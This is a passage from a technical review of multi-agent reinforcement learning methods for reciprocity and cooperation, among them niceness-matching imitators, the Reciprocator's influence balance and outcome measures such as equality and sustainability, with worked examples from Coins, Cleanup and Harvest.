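The measure adapts Value of Interaction, which Wang, Wang and colleagues used in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) to encourage exploration in games where all agents share one goal. Value of Interaction averages over the other agent's positions and actions, whereas Zhou and colleagues keep the state fixed and score one action at a time.

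In Coins, they estimate the influence on immediate reward and the influence on the future separately:

value influence = [rⱼ(actual) − rⱼ(usual)] + γ Σ [p(s′ | actual) − p(s′ | usual)] Vⱼ(s′)

The first part is the change in j's reward at this step. The second is the change in the probability of each possible next state s′, multiplied by how much that state is worth to j. (Zhou and colleagues write the second bracket as 1 − p(usual)/p(actual) and do not weight it by p(actual), as it would need to be for the two sides to be equal. This is presumably a slip.)

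In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent gets 3 extra points if its partner cooperates instead of defecting. If the partner cooperates with probability p, its value influence is 3(1 − p) when it cooperates and −3p when it defects. A partner that always cooperates (p = 1) therefore has a value influence of zero.

| How often the partner cooperates | Influence when it cooperates | Influence when it defects |
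|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| 50% | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 90% | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| 100% | 0 | −3 |

The more reliably a partner cooperates, the less credit it gets for each cooperative move. If it cooperates with probability p, its average influence is p × 3(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 3p, which is zero for every p, so a partner who always cooperates gets the same total as one who always defects. In Zhou and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish learner's measured influence fell to 0 once its moves became predictable.

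The niceness network has the same property, since Q − V also averages to zero over the innovator's usual actions. This is less of a problem here because the network scores both agents against the same baseline. If the innovator always cleans and the imitator does not, the imitator still scores lower.

Zhou and colleagues train the baseline on stored games from a *replay buffer* and update it only periodically, so it changes slowly. Suppose a partner used to cooperate half the time and now cooperates 90% of the time. Against the old baseline, cooperating still scores +1.5 and defecting −1.5, so the partner's average influence is +1.2 instead of 0. This average measures how much more cooperative the partner has become, and the agent can reward the improvement until the baseline catches up.

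The baseline updates slowly because a partner could otherwise defect for a while to lower the standard and then get credit for ordinary behaviour. Slow updates also make training more stable, because the agent's reward does not shift with every change in either policy.

These delays are fairly short, and they only postpone the fall to zero. In Coins, the buffer holds the last four batches of games, about 262,000 steps, and the baseline updates after every batch. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where agents learn from sampled games, the buffer holds only one batch and the baseline updates after every third batch.

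**A cooperative standard.** Another way to avoid the problem is to compare the partner with a cooperative agent instead of with its own habits. Morri and colleagues do this for two players. At each step, their agent calculates how much less the partner's action was worth than the action of a cooperative partner would have been on average:

shortfall = Σ_b π_C(b) Q_C(s, own action, b) − Q_C(s, own action, partner's action)

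The agent does not know how an ideal partner would behave, so it uses its own cooperative policy π_C as a stand-in. Q_C is its value estimate for cooperative play. The running score is

G = max(0, previous G + shortfall)

A partner who steadily defects keeps adding to G, because the standard is not an average of that partner's own behaviour. G cannot go below zero, so a partner cannot build up credit for a later defection by behaving well first. This measure also relies on the players having similar roles, but less strictly. They need the same actions and must rank the outcomes in the same order, but their payoffs can differ.

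Value influence can be measured even when players have different roles, because the agent estimates each player's return separately. But measuring it requires more information. Zhou and colleagues assume that agents see the full state, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards. An agent could measure how its partner affects it using only its own rewards, but it needs the partner's rewards to learn how its own actions affect the partner.

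### Classifying a partner's play

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, train a classifier to judge how cooperative a partner is from the way it plays. They begin with a cooperative policy π_c and a defecting policy π_d, which they get by changing how much each player's reward counts in training. Mixing the two gives everything in between:

π_w = w × π_c + (1 − w) × π_d

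The weight w is the policy's *cooperation degree*. It only ranks policies, so a policy with degree 0.6 is more cooperative than one with degree 0.3, but not twice as cooperative.

They then collect sequences of game screens and label each sequence 1 if the player used the cooperative policy and 0 if it used the defecting policy. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one screen to the next, learns to predict the label. It outputs the probability that the player is using the cooperative policy. The network also learns to reconstruct the screens, which helps it pick out useful features and speeds up training.

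The classifier was trained only on the two extremes, so Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether it could also rate mixtures, using degrees from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its output rose almost linearly with the true degree. The slope and height of the line depend on the observing agent's own policy, so the researchers fit a separate line for each of that agent's policies.

The classifier measured cooperativeness in two games, Gathering and Apple-Pear. In Gathering, the main clue is how often the partner fires its beam, and the classifier took 40 to 70 screens at a time as input. In Apple-Pear, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. Each player gets 1 point for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 points per step. A cooperator leaves the other player's favourite alone, while a defector takes both fruits. For this game, the classifier took only 3 to 8 screens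 at a time.

During play, the classifier needs only the states of the game, not the partner's actions or rewards. But it requires training the two policies and collecting thousands of labelled sequences beforehand. It also makes predictable mistakes. In Apple-Pear, a defector close to its favourite fruit behaves the same way as a cooperator, so the classifier is likely to label it as one. This mistake helps when two of these agents start out defecting, because each quickly classifies the other as cooperative.

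The classifier also becomes less accurate when the partner changes policy often, because the agent needs several episodes to detect a change. In Gathering, each new estimate moves the running estimate only 2% of the way toward it, so half of an outdated estimate remains after 34 steps. A more serious concern is that all the partners in these tests used the two training policies or mixtures of them. A partner that defects in some other way, such as racing ahead to the apples without firing, might be misclassified as a cooperator.

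### What the group achieves

The scores so far describe one agent's conduct. To find out whether a group has solved its dilemma, researchers also measure outcomes. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) argues that no single number can track a group with mixed motives, and introduced four: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the last being how much of the time agents spend in play and not knocked out by a beam. Hughes and colleagues use the first three and add the number of waste cells cleaned in Cleanup. With Rᵢ for agent i's return over a game and N for the number of agents, the main three are:

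- *Collective return*: Σᵢ Rᵢ, often divided by the length of the game.
- *Equality*: 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- *Sustainability*: the average time at which agents collect rewards.

**Collective return** can rise without more cooperation. Jaques and colleagues found that groups in Harvest did very well when one agent failed to learn to collect apples, because the others had one less competitor. They excluded those runs from their main results. As an alternative, they multiplied collective return by equality.

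A high collective return can also depend on a few agents doing nearly all the work. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in their version of Cleanup with a bonus for how well the others did. The group collected 1,530 apples, more than with any other method in their comparison. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

**Equality** can stay high even when one agent earns nothing. If four agents earn 375 each and the fifth earns nothing, equality is 0.8. If one of the five earns everything, it is 0.2, not 0. For two players, Morri and colleagues use a different formula, 1 − |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂), which gives 0 when one player gets everything, whereas the Gini version gives 0.5. Equality scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Both formulas are undefined when the total reward is zero, as it can be in Coins.

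Mohamed and colleagues prefer *Nash welfare*, which is close to the geometric mean of the agents' returns. It equals the average return if everyone earns the same and falls sharply if anyone earns nothing. If four agents earn 375 each and one earns 0, the average return is 300 but Nash welfare is only 114. The group that collected 1,530 apples had a Nash welfare of 70. Agents trained with a different method collected about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and their Nash welfare was 270. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many games before comparing agents, so a group whose members take turns cleaning counts as equal.

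**Sustainability** matters most in Harvest. Eccles and colleagues measure it as the average share of the game that has passed when agents collect their apples. Harvesting at a steady rate gives 0.5. Their selfish agents scored 0.1 because they stripped most of the field early. A high score does not necessarily mean a good harvest, since a group that ate nothing for the first 900 of the 1,000 steps and then stripped the field would score above 0.9.

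None of these outcomes shows which agent cooperated. Rewards can even be misleading, since an agent earns nothing while it cleans the river. Inequity-averse agents have this problem too, because they compare smoothed totals of past rewards. An agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that has just cleaned, even if apples are about to grow for both.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Conduct or outcome | Hand-written or learned | Information needed | Symmetric roles needed |
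|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written scores (Eccles and colleagues) | Conduct | Hand-written | The coins, waste or apples each agent takes | No, but a fair comparison assumes equal opportunities |
| Niceness network (Eccles and colleagues) | Conduct, by its expected effect | Learned | The partner's states and actions, own rewards | Yes |
| Value influence (Zhou and colleagues) | Conduct, by its expected effect | Learned | Full state, everyone's actions and rewards | No |
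| Shortfall from cooperation (Morri and colleagues) | Conduct, by its expected effect | Learned | Full state, the partner's actions, own rewards | Partly: same actions and same ranking of outcomes |
| Cooperation-degree classifier (Wang, Hao and colleagues) | Conduct, by its resemblance to known policies | Learned from labelled examples | Sequences of states; both players' rewards in advance training | No, but each role needs its own training data |
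| Collective return, equality, sustainability | Outcome | Hand-written | Everyone's rewards and when they arrived | No |

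## Paying an agent to match its partner's conduct

Once agents have cooperativeness scores, a designer can reward one agent for keeping its score close to another's. In the design of Eccles and colleagues, imitators get the environment reward but are penalized whenever their niceness score differs from the innovator's. The innovator is a selfish learner that trains alongside them. In *The Imitation Game*, a three-page account of the same work, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) hypothesize that because imitators respond quickly, kindness by the innovator leads to kindness by everyone, and the innovator shares in the benefit.

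### The reward and its scaling

At each step, an imitator's intrinsic reward is

intrinsic reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N is the running niceness score, in which each act loses 5% of its weight per step. The reward is zero when the imitator's and innovator's scores are equal and negative otherwise. An imitator that cleans much more of the river than the innovator loses as much reward as one that cleans much less. If there are several imitators, each compares itself only with the innovator.

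The raw penalties differ enormously between games. With the hand-written scores, one theft in Coins creates a squared gap of at most 1. In Cleanup, an agent that removes waste at every step approaches a score of 20, so its squared gap with an idle agent approaches 400. Eccles and colleagues therefore rescale the penalty:

training reward = environment reward + c × intrinsic reward / average size of the intrinsic reward

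The average runs over a batch of recent experience, and c is a weight that they tuned for each game. (Their printed formula divides by the mean of the intrinsic reward, which is negative. Dividing one negative number by another would turn the penalty into a bonus for mismatching, so the divisor must be the size of the mean, without its sign.)

They describe c as the share of the total absolute reward that comes from matching. The formula actually does something slightly different, which is to fix the average penalty at c points per step, whatever the game pays. Their settings fit the formula better than the description, since one of them is 3.0 and a share cannot exceed 1. Taken at face value, the formula gives these average penalties:

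| Game | c with the hand-written score | Average penalty per game | c with the niceness network | Average penalty per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (500 steps) | 0.1 | 50 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Cleanup (1,000 steps) | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Harvest (1,000 steps) | 3.0 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

Some of these are large. A Coins player that takes every coin of its own colour and no others earns about 25 points when its partner does the same. In Harvest an agent can eat at most one apple per step, so with the hand-written score the average penalty is at least three times what the agent can earn from the game.

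The scaling also prevents the imitator from lowering its average penalty by matching better, because the total penalty for a batch is fixed and divided among the mismatches in it. With c = 0.1 in Coins, the penalty for an unanswered theft is about 10 points if there is one every 100 steps, and about 100 points if there is one every 1,000 steps. The pressure to match therefore stays strong as the agents become more cooperative, but the scaling also magnifies the penalties for mismatches that the imitator could not avoid.

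### Axelrod's properties as design rules

Eccles and colleagues turned each of Axelrod's four properties into a requirement on the imitator.

- **Clear:** the imitator must respond within a single game. The short memory of the niceness score takes care of this, because a change in the innovator's conduct alters the penalty within a few dozen steps.
- **Provocable:** the imitator must answer bad behaviour with bad behaviour. It gains by doing so because the penalty also applies to an agent that is nicer than its partner.
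- **Forgiving:** the decay factor must be below 1. If it were exactly 1, a theft at the start of a game would count in full until the end, and the imitator could close the gap only by stealing a coin in return.
- **Nice:** imitators should not behave antisocially at the start of training.

The formula does not enforce the last of these. Two agents that steal at the same rate have equal scores and no penalty. The imitators' good conduct early in training must have another cause, perhaps inexperience, because an agent that has not yet learned to find apples cannot strip a field of them.

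The decay factor sets the balance between provocability and forgiveness, since a slower decay keeps the imitator retaliating for longer. Eccles and colleagues used 0.95 in every experiment and report no results for other values.

### One theft, step by step

Suppose neither player in Coins has stolen anything, and the innovator then takes one of the imitator's coins. The innovator's hand-written niceness score drops to −1. Five steps later it has recovered to −0.95⁵, or about −0.77. If the imitator has not retaliated, its own score is 0 and the squared gap between the two scores is 0.77², about 0.60. If the imitator has just taken one of the innovator's coins, its score is −1 and the squared gap is only (1 − 0.77)², about 0.05.

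The advantage of retaliating disappears as the offence fades:

| Steps since the theft | Weight of the theft | Squared gap without retaliation | Squared gap just after retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

A theft loses half its weight in about 14 steps, and after that, stealing a coin in return widens the gap. The imitator therefore has only 13 steps to retaliate for a single theft. About 50 coins appear in a 500-step game, so if both colours are equally common, a coin of the innovator's colour appears about once every 20 steps. The chance that at least one appears within 13 steps is about 49%. A coin of that colour already on the board improves the imitator's chances, but the imitator still has to reach it before the innovator does.

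Repeated thefts are easier for the imitator to reciprocate because their weights add up. If an innovator steals one coin every 20 steps, its score averages about −1, and the imitator can match that by stealing at about the same rate, without timing each theft.

### How the innovator comes to benefit from restraint

The innovator and the imitators learn at the same time, with the same algorithm (A3C, plus a correction for experience collected by slightly outdated policies) and the same small network. The network ends in a recurrent layer, which lets an agent's current action depend on what it saw earlier. An imitator needs this memory because the right response depends on what the innovator did several steps ago.

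At first, the agents act more or less at random. An imitator that steals while the innovator is stealing gets a smaller penalty than one that steals while the innovator is behaving well. Policy-gradient training therefore makes the imitator more likely to steal when the innovator steals and less likely to steal when the innovator behaves well, so the imitator's conduct starts to depend on the innovator's.

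This dependence changes what the innovator learns. The innovator gains 1 point when it steals a coin and loses 2 when the imitator steals one from it. Once each theft by the innovator leads, on average, to more than half an extra theft by the imitator, stealing lowers the innovator's return. Its ordinary training then makes it steal less, even though it has no model of the imitator and isn't rewarded for helping it. If the imitator stole just as often whatever the innovator did, the innovator would gain nothing by holding back.

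A lone innovator has more influence in a larger group because more imitators can follow it. If four imitators follow it to the river in Cleanup, it benefits from the work of five cleaners while giving up only its own time collecting apples. Without followers, it would give up the same time for a fifth of the cleaning.

### Coins

Coins is the two-player test, with one innovator and one imitator. Eccles and colleagues compared pairs of selfish learners with pairs whose imitator was either hand-written or used a niceness network. Pairs with either kind of imitator had higher joint scores than the selfish pairs and collected a larger share of coins in their own colour. The hand-written imitator's pattern of coin collection stayed close to the innovator's throughout training. Most of the results for this game, as for the other two, are training curves without printed totals.

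The reward encourages that closeness, but the closeness does not by itself show tit-for-tat. The curves show how the agents' habits changed during training, and an imitator that had learned to steal at the innovator's usual rate, without reacting to individual thefts, could produce similar ones. The change in the innovator is better evidence, because the innovator had no reason to give up stealing unless the imitator's response made stealing less rewarding.

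Neither imitator produced the near-perfect cooperation that approximate Markov tit-for-tat, Lerer and Peysakhovich's planning-based agent, had reached in the same game. Eccles and colleagues attribute this to their imitators' less distinct reciprocity, which gives the innovator a weaker signal. They suggest making the imitator match the highest or lowest niceness in the innovator's recent past instead of a fading total. This would push the imitator's responses towards the extremes, but they did not test it. The short window for retaliation may also have contributed, since an innovator that steals only occasionally will often see no response.

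### Cleanup

In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators, and the comparison group was five selfish learners. Groups with either kind of imitator earned far more and cleaned far more waste than the selfish group. Imitators using the niceness network performed nearly as well by the end of training as those using the hand-written score, although the network had to learn during training that cleaning helps others. This is the strongest result for the niceness network, because the benefit of cleaning is delayed and goes to whoever is near the apples.

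The agents' contributions were reasonably equal, so the innovator must have done some of the cleaning itself. Collective return alone would not show that the innovator had changed, since four hard-working imitators could have done all the cleaning while it did none. Eccles and colleagues also report that, in all three games, every agent in the groups with imitators did better than the selfish agents did, so the innovator gained too.

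In a game that Eccles and colleagues describe as representative, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, several imitators joined it, and then everyone ate apples. The matching reward explains this pattern. While the innovator cleans, its niceness score rises, and the imitators must clean too in order to match it. After the innovator leaves for the apples, its score halves about every 14 steps, so an imitator that stays at the river soon scores higher than the innovator and no longer matches it.

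The same reward discourages a division of labour. If one agent cleans all the time while another eats, the gap between their scores is as large as possible, even though the best joint plans divide the work this way. Eccles and colleagues' imitators solve the dilemma by all taking part in both cleaning and eating, which is fairer but probably wastes time walking back and forth.

### Harvest

Harvest again had one innovator and four imitators. Selfish groups did well early in training because they were still bad at finding apples. As they improved, they stripped the field earlier and earlier, and their collective return fell. They ended with a sustainability of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for steady harvesting.

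With the niceness network, groups with imitators went through the same collapse, exhausting the apples faster as the agents became more skilled. Sustainability and collective return later rose again. In Eccles and colleagues' explanation of the recovery, the network has to learn which ways of harvesting are sustainable before the imitators can match the innovator's restraint, and the innovator gains nothing from restraint until they do.

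The order of events fits this explanation and also suggests that the imitators did not meet the requirement to be nice for long. They joined in the overharvesting once they were able to, yet the group still stopped overharvesting later. Matching may not have made overharvesting stable, because an innovator that varied its behaviour at random could still discover that restraint led to more apples later.

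The hand-written score led to a quicker recovery, a higher return and better sustainability than the niceness network. An imitator with this score does not have to learn what counts as cooperative, so it gives the innovator a clear response sooner. Eccles and colleagues stopped these runs early to save computing time, once they were consistently ahead of the niceness network, so the curves do not show how large the gap would have been after equal training.

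Returns in Harvest stayed fairly equal throughout, which Eccles and colleagues interpret as a sign that the imitators were matching the innovator. This is weak evidence, because five equally quick selfish agents would also earn equal returns while ruining the field. The sustainability curve is more informative because it measures restraint directly.

In the sample game from the niceness-network run, the innovator took a sustainable path through the apples and the imitators tried to match it, but the group still nearly destroyed the field. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity may help the imitators learn, because each agent's choices affect the others more when few apples are left, which gives the niceness network a stronger signal. If so, these groups may tend to settle close to depleting the field, where reciprocity is easiest to learn.

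### Which parts of the imitator matter

The niceness-network imitator adds two things to ordinary training: the matching reward and the loss that keeps its policy close to the innovator's. In Cleanup, Eccles and colleagues removed each one in turn.

| Matching reward | Policy-copying loss | Result in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cooperation |
| Yes | No | Cooperation in some runs, with less consistent results across random seeds |
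| No | Yes | No better than selfish agents |

Matching niceness therefore produces cooperation, while copying the policy makes the result more reliable. Cooperation also declined when copies of a trained innovator kept learning together without imitators.

These tests do not compare the reciprocating agents with four agents rewarded for being kind whatever the innovator does. That comparison would show how much of the gain depends on reciprocity. Unconditionally kind agents would probably also raise the collective return in Cleanup, since they would keep the river clean. But the innovator would have no incentive to help them, so its share of the cleaning would be the measure to compare.

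### Who influences whom

To find out whether the imitators were responding to the innovator during play, Eccles and colleagues recorded games of Cleanup and trained a separate neural network to predict each agent's next action. This *graph network* treats every agent, apple and piece of waste as a point and keeps a list of numbers for the connection from each point to each other point. The size of that list measures how much the first agent's behaviour helps to predict the second's. They found the following averages:

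| Group | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on the innovator | Imitators' influence on each other | Selfish learners' influence on each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five selfish learners | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Hand-written imitators | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Niceness-network imitators | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

The innovator's influence was more than three times the level between selfish agents when the imitators were hand-written, but only 30% above that level when they used niceness networks. Comparisons within a group are more convincing than comparisons between groups, especially if Eccles and colleagues trained a new prediction network for each group, because then the numbers for different groups may not be on the same scale. In the group with niceness-network imitators, the innovator's influence on the imitators was about 60% greater than any other influence.

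The imitators influenced the innovator no more, or barely more, than ordinary selfish agents influenced each other. This fits the account of how the innovator learns. The imitators affect it through training over many games, which gradually makes cleaning a habit, so it does not need to react to them during a game.

This kind of influence does not prove reciprocity. An imitator that only followed the innovator around the map would also be easy to predict from the innovator's movements, and the copying loss in the niceness-network version encourages some similarity by itself. But taken together, the numbers and the ablations make it unlikely that the imitators had just learned to clean on a fixed schedule.

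### What the design depends on

Eccles and colleagues write that the niceness network can be applied to any multi-agent environment without prior knowledge. But they tuned c, the learning rate and the amount of random exploration for each game, with c ranging from 0.02 to 3.0. They do not report how badly the agents do with poorly chosen values. For the niceness network alone, c ranged only from 0.02 to 0.1, which is more encouraging. They still had to swap the colours in Coins before they could use the network, which required some knowledge of the game.

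The niceness network needs the innovator's states and actions throughout training, even when the innovator is outside the imitator's field of view. Eccles and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that people infer others' states and actions automatically, and they call a version that infers this information a valuable extension. The imitator itself acts only on its own observations, so during training it can lose reward for failing to match conduct it had no way of seeing.

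Eccles and colleagues tested only groups with one innovator, and their design does not specify whose niceness an imitator should match if there are two. If it matched their average, each innovator's behaviour would have half as much effect on the imitator, and each would have more incentive to free-ride on the other. With several innovators, the social dilemma between them could return.

They propose training several imitators to match one another, which would resemble conformity and might better model how people behave in public goods games. A test scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for evaluating groups of agents, illustrates a risk of this. In its version of Cleanup, two agents under test join five bots that clean the river whenever enough others are cleaning. Once the bots have started, they keep one another cleaning, so the agents under test can stop and eat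 apples for the rest of the game. Imitators that match only the innovator avoid this problem, because they soon stop cleaning if the innovator does.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) point out in *Wanting to be Understood* that, without an environment reward, two agents rewarded for matching each other can get the best possible score by doing nothing. In principle, the original imitators could do the same, because if nobody cleans the river, all the niceness scores are zero and so is the penalty. They have a reason to do more only because the game rewards agents for apples and the innovator is looking for ways to get them.

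Fernando and colleagues studied why agents might interact without any outside reward, so they needed a different solution. Their two agents move around a circle and sense only when they cross something, which may be the other agent, its "shadow" a fixed distance away, or a stationary object. Each agent earns one reward for reproducing a pattern of crossings it has just observed, and another for observing a pattern it has just produced. An agent that does nothing earns neither. Agents trained this way crossed each other far more often than they crossed shadows or objects. The experiment shows a way to reward matching without rewarding inactivity, but it does not test the niceness reward, because copying a pattern of crossings neither helps nor harms the other agent.

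### Replication

Later researchers have cited the innovator–imitator design more often than they have tested it, and there seems to be no published replication of its three experiments. Morri and colleagues discuss the imitators as closely related work but compare their own method with standard learning algorithms. Zhou and colleagues, who also use Coins and an intrinsic reward for reciprocity, leave the imitators out of their review of earlier methods. It is therefore still unclear how the main designs would compare under the same rules.

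*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* restates the original formulas in tidier notation but changes the baseline for the imitator's niceness, so replications should use the originals. The review defines that niceness as the effect of the imitator's actions on the innovator's return, compared with the imitator's own usual behaviour. The original compares both agents with the innovator's usual behaviour. In the restated version, each agent's score would average about zero however it usually behaved, so an imitator that never cleaned could match an innovator that always did.

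## Paying an agent to repay help and harm

Eccles and colleagues' imitators lose reward whenever they are kinder or less kind than the innovator. Zhou and colleagues' agent, the *Reciprocator*, instead earns extra reward for helping a partner that has helped it and for harming one that has harmed it. This is meant to change what the partner learns, by making the partner benefit from kind acts towards the Reciprocator and suffer from unkind ones.

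### The influence balance

The Reciprocator keeps a running total for each partner, called the *influence balance*:

new balance = old balance + influence received − influence given

Influence here means value influence, the change that an action makes to another agent's expected return. The balance is positive if the partner has done the Reciprocator more good than it has had in return, and negative if it has done more harm. At each step the Reciprocator earns

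reciprocal reward = old balance × influence given

Both players move at the same time, so using the old balance makes the reward depend on the partner's earlier actions, not its current one.

Suppose the balance is zero and the partner does something that costs the Reciprocator 2 points. The Reciprocator can then retaliate in full or do the partner a small kindness:

| Step | Old balance | Influence received | Influence given | Reciprocal reward | New balance |
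|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner does harm | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Then, if the Reciprocator retaliates | −2 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Or, if it is kind instead | −2 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −3 |

Retaliating earns the agent 4 points and clears the partner's debt, while being kind loses it 2 points and increases the debt. Zhou and colleagues took the running total from Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent, which adds up how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. They subtract the Reciprocator's own influence on its partner because otherwise it could keep earning reward for retaliating against a single offence.

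The formula rewards quick repayment. Two retaliations of −1 earn 2 points and then 1, for a total of 3, while a single retaliation of −2 earns 4. It also rewards excessive retaliation, since −3 earns 6. The extra harm leaves a balance of +1, so later kindness earns reward, but the Reciprocator loses no reward for the excess. An imitator does lose reward if it retaliates too much.

In Zhou and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. They weight the reciprocal reward by 5, so cooperating earns the Reciprocator an extra 5 × 2 × balance. This outweighs the lost point if the balance is above 0.1. Below that, the Reciprocator does better in that round by defecting. The reward is reciprocal because the bonus for cooperating grows with the partner's past kindness.

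### A partner who does nothing

Under this formula, the Reciprocator can earn a point every two steps by alternately helping and hurting a partner that has no influence on it. When the balance is zero, a helpful act of +1 earns nothing and lowers the balance to −1. A harmful act of −1 then earns +1 and returns the balance to zero, so the cycle can repeat.

This follows from a general rule. With an inactive partner, the new balance is the old one minus the influence given, so

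old balance × influence given = ½ × (old balance² − new balance² + influence given²)

Summing these amounts over a game cancels all the squared balances except the first and last. If both are zero, the total reciprocal reward is half the sum of the squared influences, so any mixture of help and harm that cancels out earns some reward. This happens because the subtraction that lets the Reciprocator return a balance to zero also turns an unreturned favour into a debt.

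This follows arithmetically from the printed formula, but Zhou and colleagues do not report any agent behaving this way. Their adapting baseline should also reduce the reward from the cycle. Suppose a kind act is worth 2 points more to the partner than a harmful one. While the Reciprocator chooses between them at random, their influences are +1 and −1. Once it follows the cycle 90% of the time at each stage, the baseline accounts for most of its behavior, and the influences shrink to +0.2 and −0.2. A full cycle then earns 0.04 points instead of 1.

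The baseline can do this only if it distinguishes the kind stage of the cycle from the harmful one. It can in the Prisoner's Dilemma because Zhou and colleagues estimate usual behaviour separately for each outcome of the previous round. A baseline that averaged over all rounds would make a strictly alternating agent look random, and the cycle would keep its full value.

### Changing what the partner learns

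Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to influence what its partner learns. The partner changes its policy between games, while the agent's training counts only rewards within a game. If the agent gives up reward in one game to make its partner more cooperative in later games, its training counts only the sacrifice. The reciprocal reward immediately reinforces responses whose benefits may come only after the partner's next update.

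In Coins, a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator gains 1 point by stealing a coin. The Reciprocator's balance falls, so it earns reciprocal reward for stealing a coin in return, which takes 2 points from the partner if the penalty is 2. With a discount factor of 0.96, this loss outweighs the partner's gain if it comes within 16 steps of the theft. The partner's estimate of the value of stealing then falls, and its training makes stealing less likely. The method assumes that the partner learns to get more reward, but does not depend on knowing how it learns.

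Earlier methods of *opponent shaping* (influencing how other agents learn) needed more information than a Reciprocator does. A *LOLA* (learning with opponent-learning awareness) agent calculates how its own policy will affect its partner's next learning step and adjusts the policy accordingly. It needs the partner's network weights, or a model of the partner fitted to its behaviour, and it assumes that the partner learns by simple gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues point out that modern learning algorithms adapt their step sizes and reuse old experience, which makes their learning steps hard to predict. Other methods give agents extra actions for rewarding or fining one another, whereas a Reciprocator uses only the moves already in the game.

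In Cleanup, an imitator has to repay cleaning with cleaning, while a Reciprocator could in principle leave the cleaner some apples, because its repayment is judged only by the effect on the partner's return. This would let the agents divide the labour.

The two agents also forgive differently. Niceness scores fade with time, but the influence balance stays the same until one of the players changes it, so a partner can clear a debt only by making amends or suffering retaliation. Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode sets the balance to zero before training and shows no reset between games, so it is unclear whether debts carry over.

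A similar product appears in *Advantage Alignment*, an opponent-shaping method that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) credits to Duque and colleagues (2025). An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's usual behaviour. For two players, the method replaces the agent's advantage with

own advantage now + weight × (sum of own past advantages, discounted) × partner's advantage now

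If recent play has gone badly for the agent, this sum is negative and the agent gains by choosing actions that are bad for its partner. Duque and colleagues proved that an agent using this formula in effect steers its partner's action values. The proof does not cover the reciprocal reward, which counts only the agent's gains and losses that the partner caused and subtracts what the agent has given back. With Advantage Alignment, old harm fades with time, but retaliation does not cancel it.

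### What a Reciprocator has to observe

The Reciprocator relies on value influence, so it needs the full state of the game and every agent's actions and rewards. Morri and colleagues object that such access is often unrealistic and that it assumes some cooperation from the start, since agents with conflicting interests might well hide their rewards.

The Reciprocator also needs a lot of play against the same partner. In Coins, Zhou and colleagues use 2,048 parallel games for each update. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had to accommodate this need when they ran tournaments between learning agents. In the games with two moves, they gave the Reciprocator its partner's current policy and payoffs and let it play 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. Each match lasted 20 rounds, so the Reciprocator practised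 for 2,048 rounds for every scored round. No other entrant had practice matches.

### Two Reciprocators together

If two Reciprocators estimate influence in the same way, their balances are always equal and opposite, because what one receives the other gives. Suppose A accidentally harms B by 2 points. A's balance becomes +2 and B's becomes −2, so A can earn 4 points by making amends and B can earn 4 by retaliating. If only one of them acts, both balances return to zero. But if both act at once, A's balance becomes −2 and B's becomes +2, so A now profits from doing harm. They can keep swapping roles in this way, much as two tit-for-tat players do after an accident.

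Pairs of Reciprocators nevertheless cooperated in experiments. Zhou and colleagues first trained them in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents learn from exact expected scores rather than from sampled games. Each Reciprocator averaged −1.06 a round, compared with −1 for full mutual cooperation and −2 for full mutual defection.

In Coins, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins and averaged about 8 points per 32-step game over eight random seeds. They did much better than pairs of agents using the opponent-shaping method MFOS. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, LOLA agents that had to model their partners averaged only about 2 points per 32 steps.

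The LOLA figure comes from earlier published results, not from a new run under the same conditions, and it describes the weaker version of the method. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), about 60% of the coins that agents took were their own colour when they had to model their partners, compared with about 80% when they had direct access to their partners' weights. If both players collect the same number of coins and the victim of a theft loses 2 points, each player's score is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of coins taken in the player's own colour. Going from 60% to 80% would triple the score, from about 2 to about 6. By this rough estimate, the Reciprocators would still be ahead, but by much less.

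Lee and colleagues ran the main independent test. They paired each method with a copy of itself in four games and rescaled the scores so that the worst tournament entrant in each game got 0 and the best got 1.

| Game | Two Reciprocators | Two selfish learners |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Chicken | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Coins | 0.95 | 0.90 |

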